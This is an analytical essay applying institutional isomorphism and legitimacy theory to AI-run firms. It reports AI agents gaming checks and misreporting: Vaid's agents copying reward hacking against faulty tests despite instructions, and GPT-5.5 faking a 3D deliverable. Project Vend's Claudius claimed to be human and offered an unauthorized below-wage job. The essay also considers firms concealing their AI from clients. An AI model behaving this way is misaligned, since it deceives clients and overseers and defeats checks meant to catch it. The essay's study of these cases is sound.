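# Legitimacy and institutional isomorphism as selection pressures on AI-run organizations

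## AI-run organizations and their need for acceptance

Institutional isomorphism is the process by which organizations in the same line of activity grow alike because each needs other people's acceptance. Sociologists have studied it almost entirely in organizations that people run. In an AI-run organization, AI agents (AI systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own) make the day-to-day decisions, whether or not a human owns it. Such an organization would need a bank account and customers like any other business, so it would probably face much the same pressure to take a form that banks and customers recognize. It is an open question whether that pressure would keep it answerable to people or only reward it for looking answerable.

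### Degrees of AI control

In an AI-assisted firm, people make the decisions and use AI tools to draft, calculate or recommend. An accountancy practice that uses a chatbot to write its client letters is AI-assisted, and it is not an AI-run organization by the definition above. In an AI-managed firm, agents set the prices, order the stock and deal with customers, while a human owns the business and can step in. A still more autonomous firm has no human in effective control. Its documents may still name a person, but nobody both follows what the agents do and has the power to stop them.

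*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organizations that deploy AI agents, describes two ways agents can end up without an accountable person behind them. Someone may set an agent up to act on its own behalf, or the agent may outlive its owner or become detached from them. An owner who signs whatever the agents propose would produce nearly the same result, with no identifiable moment when control passed to the agents.

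The line between human-run and AI-run organizations is already somewhat blurred. In *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, Davis (2026) describes a possible "algorithmic corporation" with no staff and a core mission that outsiders may or may not be able to see. Davis, who teaches business and sociology at the University of Michigan, thinks the main elements exist today. The delivery company DoorDash has 23,700 employees and eight million drivers who are not employees. On platforms like this, software handles the drivers' hiring, rating, pay and dismissal. Although people run DoorDash, its drivers deal with something fairly close to an AI-managed firm.

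A company is a legal person that can own property and sign contracts, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that responsibility for its conduct stays tied to identifiable humans, who bear the consequences when it breaks the rules. No AI system has legal personhood so far. One practical obstacle is that punishment works on bodies and feelings, and an AI system cannot be jailed. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) points out one sanction that doesn't require a human to punish: states create corporations and may dissolve them at their discretion, including AI-run ones. It is less clear how effective this would be against agents that could register a new company the next morning.

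### How much of a business AI agents can run

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) measures how much paid freelance work AI agents can finish. It consists of real commissions in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the work a paid professional delivered. The agent gets the brief and the files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which it does at least as well as the professional.

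The best agent scored 2.5% at the launch. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The latest score is 41.3%, for the successor Anthropic announced on November 9 in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The other two models in Anthropic's comparison, its own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each scored about 21%, according to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026).

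Completing two-fifths of these commissions is much less than doing two-fifths of the work of a business. Scale Labs, which helped to build the index, says it excludes projects that need physical labour, long-term evaluation or direct contact with the client. Such work takes up most of a shopkeeper's week. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, make a similar point about the index and two tests like it. The tasks are well defined and self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI can do a whole profession from end to end. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that when the research institute Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks, none met its standard for an employee.

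The best-documented case for the parts of business that the index leaves out is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which an AI agent nicknamed Claudius ran a very small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic described the shop in its first phase as a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. In that phase, Claudius lost money, let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

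In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the company and its partner Andon Labs moved to newer models and gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser and constant access to what it had paid for its stock. They also made it follow procedures for checking costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic's staff counted the procedures among the most useful changes and said they had rediscovered the value of bureaucracy.

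People still stocked the shelves and had to approve every purchase, because Claudius had no access to a payment interface. They also got it out of trouble. Claudius offered a staff member a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. It was also ready to lock in a price for onions it would buy in January, until someone mentioned that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Anthropic has since replaced these models with much stronger ones, so the experiment is better read as a lower bound on what AI agents can do than as a current measure. Other trials now go further. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes one of them, Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an AI agent hires the employees.

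Project Vend provides very little evidence about acceptance, however, because the shop never had to persuade a stranger to deal with it. Anthropic provided the premises, most of the customers were Anthropic staff, and Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler in the first phase.

### What a firm has to get from others

A business outside a friendly office needs a series of consents, and each of them belongs to somebody who can say no.

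| What the firm needs | Who can refuse | A common reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Registration as a legal entity | The company registry | Missing or false details about the people behind the firm |
| A bank account | The bank | The bank cannot establish who controls the firm |
| A licence, in trades that require one | The licensing office or professional body | No qualified person takes responsibility for the work |
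| Insurance | The insurer | The insurer cannot estimate the risk |
| Capital | Investors and lenders | Doubts about repayment, or about who answers for the money |
| Supplies and labour | Suppliers and workers | Doubts about payment |
| Sales | Customers, and the platforms that reach them | Distrust, or a rule of the platform |

The bank has to ask because know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks and similar firms to find out who their clients are and who controls them. More generally, Davis observes that a firm gets its capital, labour, supplies, distribution and legal form through markets whose rules national governments largely set, so a ride-hailing company looks different in Germany than in India.

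Some of these refusals are more serious than others, since a shop can lose a customer and survive but may not survive losing its bank account. But a firm needs only one willing bank, and where it can choose among providers, it has to meet only the laxest one's standard. Company registration in the United States already comes close to this. The states make company law and compete for registration fees, and Davis says this makes it easy to set up an anonymous company, even one controlled by an AI system. He cites the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who argues that an algorithm controlling such a company could in effect exercise the company's rights, including its rights to own property and make contracts. A draft bill in Delaware would go further by openly allowing AI agents to serve as a company's legal managers.

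### Legitimacy, fields and selection

Institutional theory is the branch of sociology that explains organizations by the rules and expectations around them as well as by their efficiency. A village school keeps a timetable and an attendance register partly because these help children learn, and partly because parents and inspectors would hardly accept a place without them as a school.

In return, the school gets legitimacy, the general perception that an organization is proper, acceptable or to be expected, given shared norms and beliefs. Legitimacy saves people the trouble of checking. A patient who sees a reception desk and a certificate on the wall will usually sit down in the dentist's chair without asking for proof of skill, but would ask some questions first if the same dentist worked in the back of a van.

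The people and bodies whose perceptions count make up an organizational field, which consists of the suppliers, customers, regulators and similar organizations that together form a recognized area of activity. A bakery's field includes the flour mill, the shoppers, the food inspector and the other bakeries in town. Some members are gatekeepers, whose approval an organization needs to operate. The food inspector is a gatekeeper because the bakery cannot open without passing inspection, whereas it can open without any single shopper's approval.

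A field can push its members toward a common form through adaptation, in which members change themselves, or selection, in which the population changes because some members die or fail to start. Suppose a city begins to require a fire exit in every café. Some owners adapt by building one. Selection occurs when other cafés close and would-be owners who cannot afford a fire exit never open. A visitor a year later would find a fire exit in every café but could not tell which process had produced it.

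AI-run organizations could adapt to gatekeepers' demands faster than human firms, which change slowly because people have habits and contracts. Project Vend's overseers, for example, changed how their AI-run shop worked by rewriting its instructions. Starting another firm from the same software should also be cheap, which would give gatekeepers many more firms to select from. Adaptation and selection could therefore both be quick, and the field would soon fill with the kinds of organizations that gatekeepers accept.

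### Two answers to the same question

In the hopeful case, the gatekeepers let through firms that people can really understand and correct. A bank wants to know who is in charge, an insurer wants records of past losses, and a customer with a complaint wants someone to take it to. A firm that cannot satisfy them does not open or does not last. The survivors would have a "human-legible form", meaning a structure, a record and a chain of responsibility that people can follow, question and act on. Project Vend had this on a small scale. The onion contract was stopped because the agents discussed it in plain English where staff could read it, and a human objection was enough to end it.

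The other answer is that the same need for acceptance selects firms that are good at appearing understandable and correctable. Gatekeepers mostly see documents, and writing a document takes less work than carrying out the practice it describes, especially when an AI agent writes it. Project Vend is also an example of this, though nobody there meant to deceive anyone. Anthropic placed a second agent, Seymour Cash, above Claudius as chief executive to impose some discipline. This is a familiar control on an organization chart, but in practice Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled. The two agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots.

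The Remote Labor Index provides a clearer example. One commission asked for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking image made with an image generator, but its 3D model was untextured and malformed. Human evaluators caught the fake, but they had to open the 3D file to do so. The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, calibrated on earlier models, which put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, compared with the 6.25% found by human evaluators. These results come from freelance projects, not companies, so they only suggest what might happen at a bank or a licensing office. They suggest that the outcome depends on how closely the checker inspects the work, so the two answers could each be right for different checkers.

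This matters more because AI agents may not reliably pursue their owners' goals. Anthropic suspects that Claudius made many of its bad deals because its training to be helpful led it to treat customers as a friend would. That divergence from its owner's goals was mild, cost little and was easy to see. A more capable agent could drift further in a firm where nobody reads the messages. If acceptance depends on real legibility, there is a fair chance that a bank or an auditor will expose the drift by asking a question the firm cannot answer, and somebody can then correct the firm or cut it off. But if appearances are enough, the paperwork stays in order while the conduct changes, and each approval gives the next gatekeeper a reason to look less closely. This could happen without any agent planning it, if the firms with the most convincing records got the accounts and licences and people then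 started more firms like them. The owner would have only the same records as the bank, and so would be no better able to detect the change.

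## Why organizations come to resemble one another

The standard explanation of why organizations grow alike comes from *The Iron Cage Revisited*, an article the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell published in 1983. Both had already seen variety shrink in the fields they studied, as Harrison (2024) recounts in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*. DiMaggio had studied performance halls in nineteenth-century New England, which at first offered both minstrel shows and Shakespeare readings but later kept popular and elite culture apart. Powell had studied American publishing, where general family firms became specialized trade, scholarly and popular houses as large corporations bought them.

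The title of DiMaggio and Powell's paper "The Iron Cage Revisited" comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, who used the image of an iron cage for the limits that bureaucracy and rational calculation place on people. Weber thought the state and the market economy were spreading bureaucracy. DiMaggio and Powell added the professions and argued that organizations often adopt bureaucratic forms without becoming more efficient.

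### Competition and acceptance

"The Iron Cage Revisited" (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) asks, "What makes organizations so similar?" Competition is part of the answer. If one kind of oven wastes less fuel, bakeries without it lose money until they buy one or close. In this process, called competitive isomorphism, organizations grow alike because the market removes less efficient forms. Institutional isomorphism can occur without any gain in efficiency. A bakery that writes a hygiene policy because inspectors expect one becomes more like its neighbours, even if its kitchen is no cleaner than before.

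In *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, Beckert (2010) points out that DiMaggio and Powell wanted to explain convergence among organizations where it happens, without claiming that it matters more than divergence. They did not think organizations always converge. Powell (2023) summarized the theory in 75 words in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture with the same title as their original article. Where competition and selection on performance are intense, competition alone makes organizations in the same niche alike. Elsewhere, they may still become more similar if they belong to a well-structured field, meaning roughly that they deal with each other often and know they are in the same business. At least one of three conditions must also hold: they answer to the same formal or informal rules, they cannot tell what leads to success, or professions and certifiers are active among them.

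### Three pressures toward similarity

Coercive pressure comes from those an organization depends on and from the expectations of the wider society. Law is the plainest example, but DiMaggio and Powell also cited gentler ones, including a case from the sociologist Ann Swidler's study of "free schools", which tried to do without ordinary authority. Although no law told it how to govern itself, one of these schools created the post of principal because the district superintendent needed somebody to negotiate with.

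Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. An organization that doesn't know what will work copies one that seems to be doing well. One of the article's examples is late nineteenth-century Japan, whose government sent officials to study the courts, army and police in France, the navy and postal system in Britain, and banking in the United States. Copying can also be less deliberate, as when employees change jobs and take their habits with them.

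Normative pressure comes from professional standards. Accountants or hospital managers with similar training tend to see the same problems and choose the same solutions, and professional associations keep them in touch afterwards. Employers add to this pressure by hiring people who resemble their current staff. Applicants can also start conforming before they are hired. Harrison describes how Powell saw his colourfully dressed students change into navy jackets and white shirts in the bathrooms before interviews with consulting firms.

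These pressures were hard to separate at WNET, the New York public television station that Powell had studied. The station depended on government money and faced deep budget cuts, which gave it a motive to change and a reason not to upset its critics in Washington. It hired consultants, who recommended replacing its many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, a model they were also selling to others. According to the 1983 article, the new structure duplicated some services, and executives doubted that it was more efficient. They adopted it anyway because they expected corporate sponsors and business partners to see it as a sign that a sleepy nonprofit was becoming businesslike.

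*Politics and Programs*, a chapter on WNET and Connecticut's public television network, describes stations that had to prove they were different from commercial television while their funders demanded the broad audiences that commercial television attracts. An organization can therefore face pressure to resemble others and to differ from them at the same time.

### When the pressures should be strong

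DiMaggio and Powell set out twelve hypotheses, six about single organizations and six about whole fields. They predicted that an organization will come to resemble those it relies on for resources, especially if it has few alternative sources. They also predicted that a field will become more uniform if all its members draw on one source of support or deal often with the state.

"The Iron Cage Revisited" predicts that organizations will copy one another more when people cannot tell which methods produce which results, or when an organization's goals are ambiguous. A school that must produce "good citizens," for example, has no agreed way to check whether it has done so, but it can at least look like a school that others admire. The paper also predicts that organizations will converge faster in fields with few visible models to copy, and that they will grow more alike the more they hire on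 academic credentials and the more their managers take part in trade and professional associations.

These predictions are specific enough to test, but researchers have done so unevenly. Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein (1999), in *The Social Construction of Organizational Knowledge*, traced how scholars had used the article and found that they gave mimetic pressure far more attention than coercive or normative pressure. This matters because imitation is much easier to infer than to prove. If several hospitals adopt the same billing system, they may be copying each other, but they may also share an insurer that requires it or have managers who took the same degree course.

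### How strong they are among human organizations

Heugens and Lander (2007), in *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage*, pooled 234 effect sizes from 51 studies. Of these, 89 concerned mimetic pressure, 56 coercive and 39 normative, so the imbalance toward mimetic pressure that Mizruchi and Fein had noticed remained. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the average correlations between pressure and similarity were small, at .07 for coercive, .09 for mimetic and .10 for normative pressure. Squaring these figures shows that each pressure accounts for about 1% or less of the variation in similarity.

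The results vary considerably around the averages. Heugens and Lander also distinguished similarity of policies, such as a common strategy or practice, from similarity of structure.

| Pressure, as researchers measured it | Correlation with similar policies | Correlation with similar structures |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on others for resources (coercive) | .21 | .00 |
| Government mandates (coercive) | .13 | .02 |
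| Copying large or successful organizations (mimetic) | .07 | .19 |
| Copying what many others do (mimetic) | .08 | Too few results |
| Copying what worked for others (mimetic) | .01 | Too few results |
| Staff with similar formal training (normative) | .31 | No results |
| Professional networks (normative) | .08 | .07 |

The structural figures each rest on only four to eight results, and the one for copying large or successful organizations is too imprecise to rule out zero. Still, on the evidence in the top row, organizations that depend on others tend to have similar policies but hardly more similar structures. A bank may therefore have little power to make a firm reorganize itself. Organizations also seem to copy what is common more than what has worked.

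Even these figures may overstate the support for the theory. Studies that measured organizations at a single point in time found larger effects than studies that followed them over time, and later publications found larger effects than earlier ones, perhaps because results against an established theory are harder to publish. The pressures were also weaker on private organizations than on public ones and weaker in the United States than elsewhere, and an American company run by AI agents would be in both of the weaker groups.

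Heugens and Lander then asked whether organizations benefit from conforming. They distinguished symbolic gains, such as public endorsement and a better reputation, from substantive ones, such as lower compliance costs or a higher share price. In 2007 they concluded that conformity brought only symbolic gains. In the version published in the *Academy of Management Journal*, *Structure! agency! (and other quarrels)* (Heugens and Lander, 2009), they reported that it brought both. They still found that social structure influenced organizations only weakly.

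The 2007 figures show how the verdict could change without much change in the evidence. The average correlation between conformity and substantive gains was .24, higher than the .18 for symbolic gains, although the paper's text ranks them the other way round. But the substantive results varied widely. Heugens and Lander estimated that 80% of the true correlations lay between −.15 and .63, so in some settings conformity went with worse results. For symbolic gains the range was .09 to .28. A reader could therefore report a substantive gain based on the average, or reject that conclusion because the gain doesn't hold across settings. New or reclassified studies may also have shifted the result. The correlations can't show that conforming causes success, because other organizations may have grown similar to the successful ones by copying them.

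David Deephouse's *Does Isomorphism Legitimate?* (1996), one of the studies behind the symbolic gains, directly tested the link to legitimacy among commercial banks in the Minneapolis–St Paul area. Banks with strategies close to the local norm had more approval from regulators and in the press, even after he allowed for their age, size and performance. This supports the idea that gatekeepers reward resemblance. The regulators may have had a sound reason, though, since a bank that invests very differently from its rivals could well be taking untested risks. The result also concerns what the banks did with their money, so it is little evidence of whether outsiders could understand how they were governed.

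### Dependence on banks and regulators

Coercive pressure should carry over to AI-run organizations most easily, because it works when an organization needs something from outsiders, even if no one inside shares their values. A free school that disliked hierarchy still appointed a principal, and an AI-run firm that doesn't otherwise benefit from having a director could appoint one because its bank requires a director's name.

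The pressure to conform would probably vary a lot between trades. An AI-run pharmacy would deal constantly with the state and could not easily switch to another licensing office, whereas an AI-run design studio would need no licence in most places and could look for customers anywhere. If DiMaggio and Powell are right, AI-run pharmacies should soon look much like each other and like human-run ones, while AI-run studios should stay more varied.

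Organizations can also deal with dependence without conforming. *Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory*, a meta-analysis of 147 tests, found that they respond by forming alliances and joint ventures, sharing board members, merging with others or bringing the activity in-house. An AI-run firm could sell through a human-run partner that already has the bank account, or buy a company that already holds the licence. The gatekeeper would then see only the partner or the acquired company, so the AI-run firm could keep its own structure.

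### What might replace schools and professions

Normative pressure is harder to transfer to AI agents because they do not go to university, move between employers or meet colleagues at conferences. They have processed much of what accountants and lawyers have written, so they can probably state a profession's standards better than many of its members. But an accountant who breaks those standards may lose a licence and the respect of colleagues, and an agent has neither. The loss matters because similar training has the highest correlation with similar policies in Heugens and Lander's data, though that figure comes from only seven results.

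A shared AI model could replace schooling as a source of similarity. Graduates of the same business school still differ in temperament and career, whereas two firms may run on identical copies of one model. Models from different companies also have much in common. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study comparing AI models' legal judgments with people's, lists likely reasons: developers draw on overlapping collections of web text, use similar designs, train their models to predict the next piece of text, and then adjust them with similar methods.

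Researchers dispute whether this makes the models' output alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) put open-ended questions to more than 70 language models and measured how close in meaning their answers were. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 71% to 82%, and some answers shared whole phrases. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the first paper's baseline, answers to different questions, made the comparison too easy, because any two answers to the same question will have a lot in common. The fairer comparison is with answers to the same question that express different ideas. When the critics repeated the work on 12 topics, the answers on every topic fell into more than two groups.

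*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) partly meets this objection by comparing the models with people. Across 23 models and 13 languages, the models' answers were more alike than those of human writers in every language, and most pairs of models resembled each other more than people did. Repeated answers from one model were even more alike, with a similarity of .86, compared with .75 between different models. AI models therefore probably vary less than people, even if the original study overstated how much less. None of these studies asked a model to design a company.

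A shared AI model is perhaps more like the consultants at WNET than like a business school. Arthur, a researcher at Rhode Island College, argues that consultants help spread the same restructuring from one university to the next, even where a university's own staff could do much of the analysis. A popular AI model would be in a similar position if thousands of owners asked it how to organize a business. Its developer could also change the advice for all of them at once with an update, whereas a profession usually needs years to change what its members do.

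These similarities could at first favour organizational forms that people can easily understand. Most of the text about companies that models learn from describes boards, managers and departments, so an agent setting up a firm may well produce an ordinary-looking organization chart. But knowing what a finance department looks like doesn't give the agent colleagues who would object if the department did nothing.

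### How readily AI agents copy one another

Mimetic pressure may be stronger for firms run by AI than for those run by humans. AI-run firms would be new, few people would know what makes them succeed, and there would be only a handful of examples to imitate. AI agents can also read another organization's published records in seconds and copy what they find.

The most detailed evidence that agents copy each other comes from software work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade the agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.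 An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer the test required, instead of honestly failing the test or reporting it.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

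Part of this apparent imitation was a response to the checker. When Vaid gave lone agents no example but added a sentence stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. The example also mattered because it showed agents a method that worked. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw these cheats still cheated. The agents seem to have learned both what the checker would accept and how to produce it, which is roughly the mixture of coercive and mimetic pressure that makes studies of human organizations hard to interpret.

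Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels showing which code had passed. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Warnings from honest agents helped, but their effect depended on timing. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, and 82% did if the record had already marked it as accepted. If firms behave the same way, the first few approvals will matter a great deal. Suppose a bank opens accounts for several AI-run firms whose named directors do nothing. Later firms would have an arrangement to copy and evidence that the bank accepts it, and a warning from a more careful firm might come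 too late.

These numbers are limited evidence. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one accepted, so not all AI agents copy heavily. The habit also faded when a new agent took over. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat and went straight on to a second problem, 70% cheated on it, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figure was 39%. Competing firms would also rarely show each other their work as openly as these teammates did. They would mostly see what is public, such as company filings, websites and terms of sale.

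It is also unclear whom an AI-run firm would copy. *When mimicry leads to divergence*, a study of imitation among competitors, predicts that a firm is more likely to copy how a rival does something if that activity fits with the rest of the business similarly in both firms. Otherwise the results are hard to foresee. By this reasoning, an AI-run firm with no shifts, payroll or office would learn more from other AI-run firms than from a family shop. AI-run firms could then become very similar to one another while growing less like human organizations. They might, for example, replace meetings and written minutes with a compact record format that other agents read easily but people cannot follow. Banks and regulators could still insist on a human-readable version, but the firms would then produce it only for them.

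## Three kinds of legitimacy an AI-run firm would need

If an AI-run firm produces a human-readable record only for its bank, that record might satisfy the bank but be useless to a customer with a complaint, because the customer wants to know different things. Mark Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) sorts people's judgments of organizations into three kinds.

An organization has pragmatic legitimacy when people approve of it because it serves their interests. A café owner, for example, keeps a bookkeeper who charges a fair fee and delivers tax returns on time. An organization has moral legitimacy when people believe it does the right thing, whether or not they benefit. Suchman thought moral legitimacy was harder to manipulate than pragmatic legitimacy. An organization has cognitive legitimacy when people understand what sort of organization it is and don't think to ask why it exists.

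Plenty of one kind of legitimacy doesn't always make up for a lack of another. In *Organizational Legitimacy*, a review that Suchman co-wrote, Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016) point out that many people who happily buy a state lottery ticket would never bet with a bookie, even at much better odds, so the bookie's pragmatic advantage doesn't win them over. They illustrate cognitive legitimacy with the 1960s saying that nobody ever lost their job by buying IBM. Only managers who chose another make of computer had to explain their choice.

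The review counts conformity to law as a fourth criterion, separate from morality. For a bookkeeper the two overlap considerably, because a wrong tax return raises both legal and moral questions about who is responsible. The kinds of legitimacy also overlap in practice. When early car makers entered endurance contests, the winners showed customers that their cars worked, and the contests made the whole industry more familiar and respectable.

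### How closely people look

Regulators, courts, professions, licensing boards, the media and the general public all confer legitimacy, but most of the time they don't examine what they approve. Deephouse and colleagues distinguish organizations that people accept without having looked at them recently from organizations that somebody has examined and found proper. Shoppers accept a long-established food company without checking it, while a government inspector checks it regularly. The company's position is more secure with the shoppers, presumably because it could fail any inspection. Shoppers don't check partly because they assume the inspector has. But the inspector may not look closely either, since some prominent organizations with good reputations get only a token check.

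Individuals behave in much the same way, according to a model by Leigh Plunkett Tost. They usually take their first opinion of an organization from the cues around them and rely on it until some event makes them stop and evaluate the organization. They then want to hear different things depending on what they have come to doubt.

| Kind of legitimacy | Who is likely to challenge it | What they doubt | What would reassure them |
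|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Customers, lenders, investors | Whether the organization delivers | Evidence that it works |
| Moral | Regulators, professions, campaigners, the press | Whether its conduct or purpose is right | Evidence of good character and responsibility |
| Cognitive | Anyone who meets it for the first time | What kind of organization it is | An explanation that makes sense of it |

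Researchers know much more about how organizations gain and defend legitimacy than about how they keep it, because little happens while they are keeping it. A scandal can destroy an organization, as it did Enron and its auditor Arthur Andersen, but more often the organization survives under suspicion, as BP has.

How an organization explains a failure also affects its legitimacy. Deephouse and colleagues cite Kimberly Elsbach's finding that accounts admitting a failing or appealing to accepted rules and procedures worked better than those denying responsibility or appealing to technical matters. If this carries over, an AI-run firm that blames a software update for a mistake will do worse than one that admits the mistake and points to its complaints procedure. An agent could fairly easily learn to write the better apology, even if no one at the firm follows the procedure.

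### New industries and firms that fit no category

In *Fools Rush In*, Aldrich and Fiol (1994) consider founders whose whole industry is new. Everyone knows what a bakery is, but few people know what these founders do, so they lack cognitive legitimacy. They also lack what Aldrich and Fiol call sociopolitical legitimacy, which a venture has when the public, opinion leaders and officials accept it as right under existing norms and laws. These founders have to raise money from sceptical investors and hire people whom nobody has trained for the work. The two shortages probably make each other worse, because it is hard to vouch that something is proper if you don't understand it.

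Aldrich and Fiol called their argument speculative, since hardly anyone had studied industries that failed to establish themselves. They expected collaborations between organizations to form slowly in a new industry, but Deephouse and colleagues cite a study in which solar energy producers formed them rapidly.

Unlike these founders, an AI-run firm can present itself either as a new kind of organization or as one more member of an old trade, because the way it is run is new but its trade may be centuries old. If it presents itself as new, it has to persuade people to change their standards and perhaps lobby for a new legal form. Joining the old trade is much easier for a single firm, because it only has to look like the other members.

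The best-known estimate of what a firm loses by not fitting a recognized industry category is in Ezra Zuckerman's *The Categorical Imperative* (1999). Zuckerman treated the stock market as a product market in which companies are the products, industries are the categories, and securities analysts, who assess shares for investors, are the critics. Analysts tend to follow particular industries, so if those who follow an industry ignore a company that claims to belong to it, investors apparently don't see the company as part of that industry. Using data on American firms from 1985 to 1994, Zuckerman found that firms traded at a discount when their own industries' analysts did not cover them, which he called the illegitimacy discount.

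The finding has not held up well. Goldfarb and Yan (2021), in *Revisiting Zuckerman's (1999) categorical imperative*, repeated the analysis and failed to reproduce two of its three sets of results. Using data that Zuckerman shared, they traced the inconsistency to a coding error in the original and to differences between sets of analyst data. The results were also not robust when they tested a broad range of plausible assumptions and a later period. Any single percentage for the discount would therefore be misleading, and Zuckerman's study can't support a prediction that investors will mark down AI-run firms for being hard to classify.

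The idea behind the study could still be right for some audiences. Zuckerman (2017) argues in *The Categorical Imperative Revisited* that categories are generally useful for sorting and screening possible deals, and that the pressure to fit one depends on what the audience wants and how easily it can try something unconventional and learn from the result. A café owner can give an AI-run bookkeeper one month's receipts and compare its work with last month's. A bank can't easily run a similar trial on a client who may be laundering money, because a bad result could lead to a fine. On this view, an AI-run firm would face more pressure to look conventional from its bank than from its customers.

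### An AI-managed bookkeeping firm

A hypothetical bookkeeping firm has one owner and no staff. AI agents collect clients' receipts and bank records, enter them in the ledgers, run payroll and prepare tax returns. The owner set the firm up, pays for the software and could step in at any time, but rarely looks at the ledgers.

Pragmatic legitimacy should be the easiest kind for this firm to get, because it can offer clients a better deal. It can charge less than a human bookkeeper, update the books overnight and answer questions on a Sunday. It can also offer a free first month and promise to pay any penalty its mistakes cause. Clients' approval rests mostly on what they can check for themselves, such as the fee and whether the ledger matches the bank statement. They can't easily check whether the agents treated an unusual expense correctly, and they may not find out until a tax inspection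 years later.

The firm can get cognitive legitimacy by presenting itself as an ordinary company. It needs a registered name, an address, a price list and the standard letter that sets out what a bookkeeper will do. Deephouse and colleagues quote a similar observation that entrepreneurs often describe an innovation broadly enough to fit what people already know. The firm wouldn't have to state anything false. Plenty of human bookkeepers work remotely and never meet their clients, so a café owner who deals with the firm by email would probably assume that a person is writing the replies.

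Moral legitimacy is harder to earn because it depends on who answers for harm. Suppose an agent at an AI-run firm wrongly records a café's waiters as self-employed, and for two years nobody deducts tax from their pay. The café owes the unpaid tax and a penalty. The waiters were never the firm's clients, so they didn't benefit from its low fee, and they may have lost sick pay or pension contributions.

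Nobody can fine the agent, and the company that developed its AI model may have excluded liability in its contract. That leaves the owner, who can pay compensation, perhaps through an insurer. But the waiters and the tax office will also want to know how the mistake happened and whether the agents made it in other clients' books. An owner who rarely opens a ledger can answer them only with a record that a person can follow.

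A powerful customer could insist on such a record in advance. When British Columbia decided to grant access to its timber only to contractors with acceptable safety standards, it also required them to show that their subcontractors met the standards. A large client could ask a bookkeeping firm to account for the AI services it relies on. A single café has little chance of getting such an account and would probably choose a firm by price.

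### Hiding the AI or disclosing it

The firm has reasons both to leave its AI unmentioned and to disclose it. The easiest way for it to gain cognitive legitimacy is to describe itself only as a bookkeeper, because people are more familiar with that category than with companies run by AI agents. But clients who hand over their bank records and payroll have a fair claim to know who makes the decisions. They also can't judge whether the arrangements for correcting mistakes are adequate if they wrongly believe that a person checks the work. The firm would have to disclose the AI to earn moral approval, and how much it would lose by doing so depends on how customers react to disclosed AI, which researchers have tested in experiments.

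Moral and pragmatic legitimacy can conflict as well. *A Critical Examination of the Ethics of AI-Mediated Peer Review* (Schintler, McNeely and Witte, 2023) draws on a general argument that following accepted rules often conflicts with efficiency. If the bookkeeping firm hired a qualified person to review every payroll, it would have a better answer for the waiters, but it would also be slower and more expensive, and so lose some of the advantage that won its clients.

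The firm would probably compromise by calling itself "AI-assisted". Many human bookkeepers already use AI tools, so the label is familiar and sounds candid, but clients would still picture a person making the decisions.

The firm could also describe itself differently to different people. Deephouse and colleagues suggest that an organization under challenge may do best to find out what concerns each group, then reassure enough of the groups on enough points. This is sensible advice for a human firm facing conflicting demands. An AI-run firm could follow it by fully describing its agents to the licensing office, where there is one, while referring to "our team" on its website for clients.

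That would work until one audience heard what the firm had told another, for example through a newspaper report of a regulator's decision. Clients would then reconsider the firm all at once, as in Tost's model. They would wonder whether their old ledgers were right, whether the firm had deceived them and what sort of business it was. An owner who hopes to keep the firm for twenty years has good reason to avoid this, but an owner who can close the company and start another from the same software has less.

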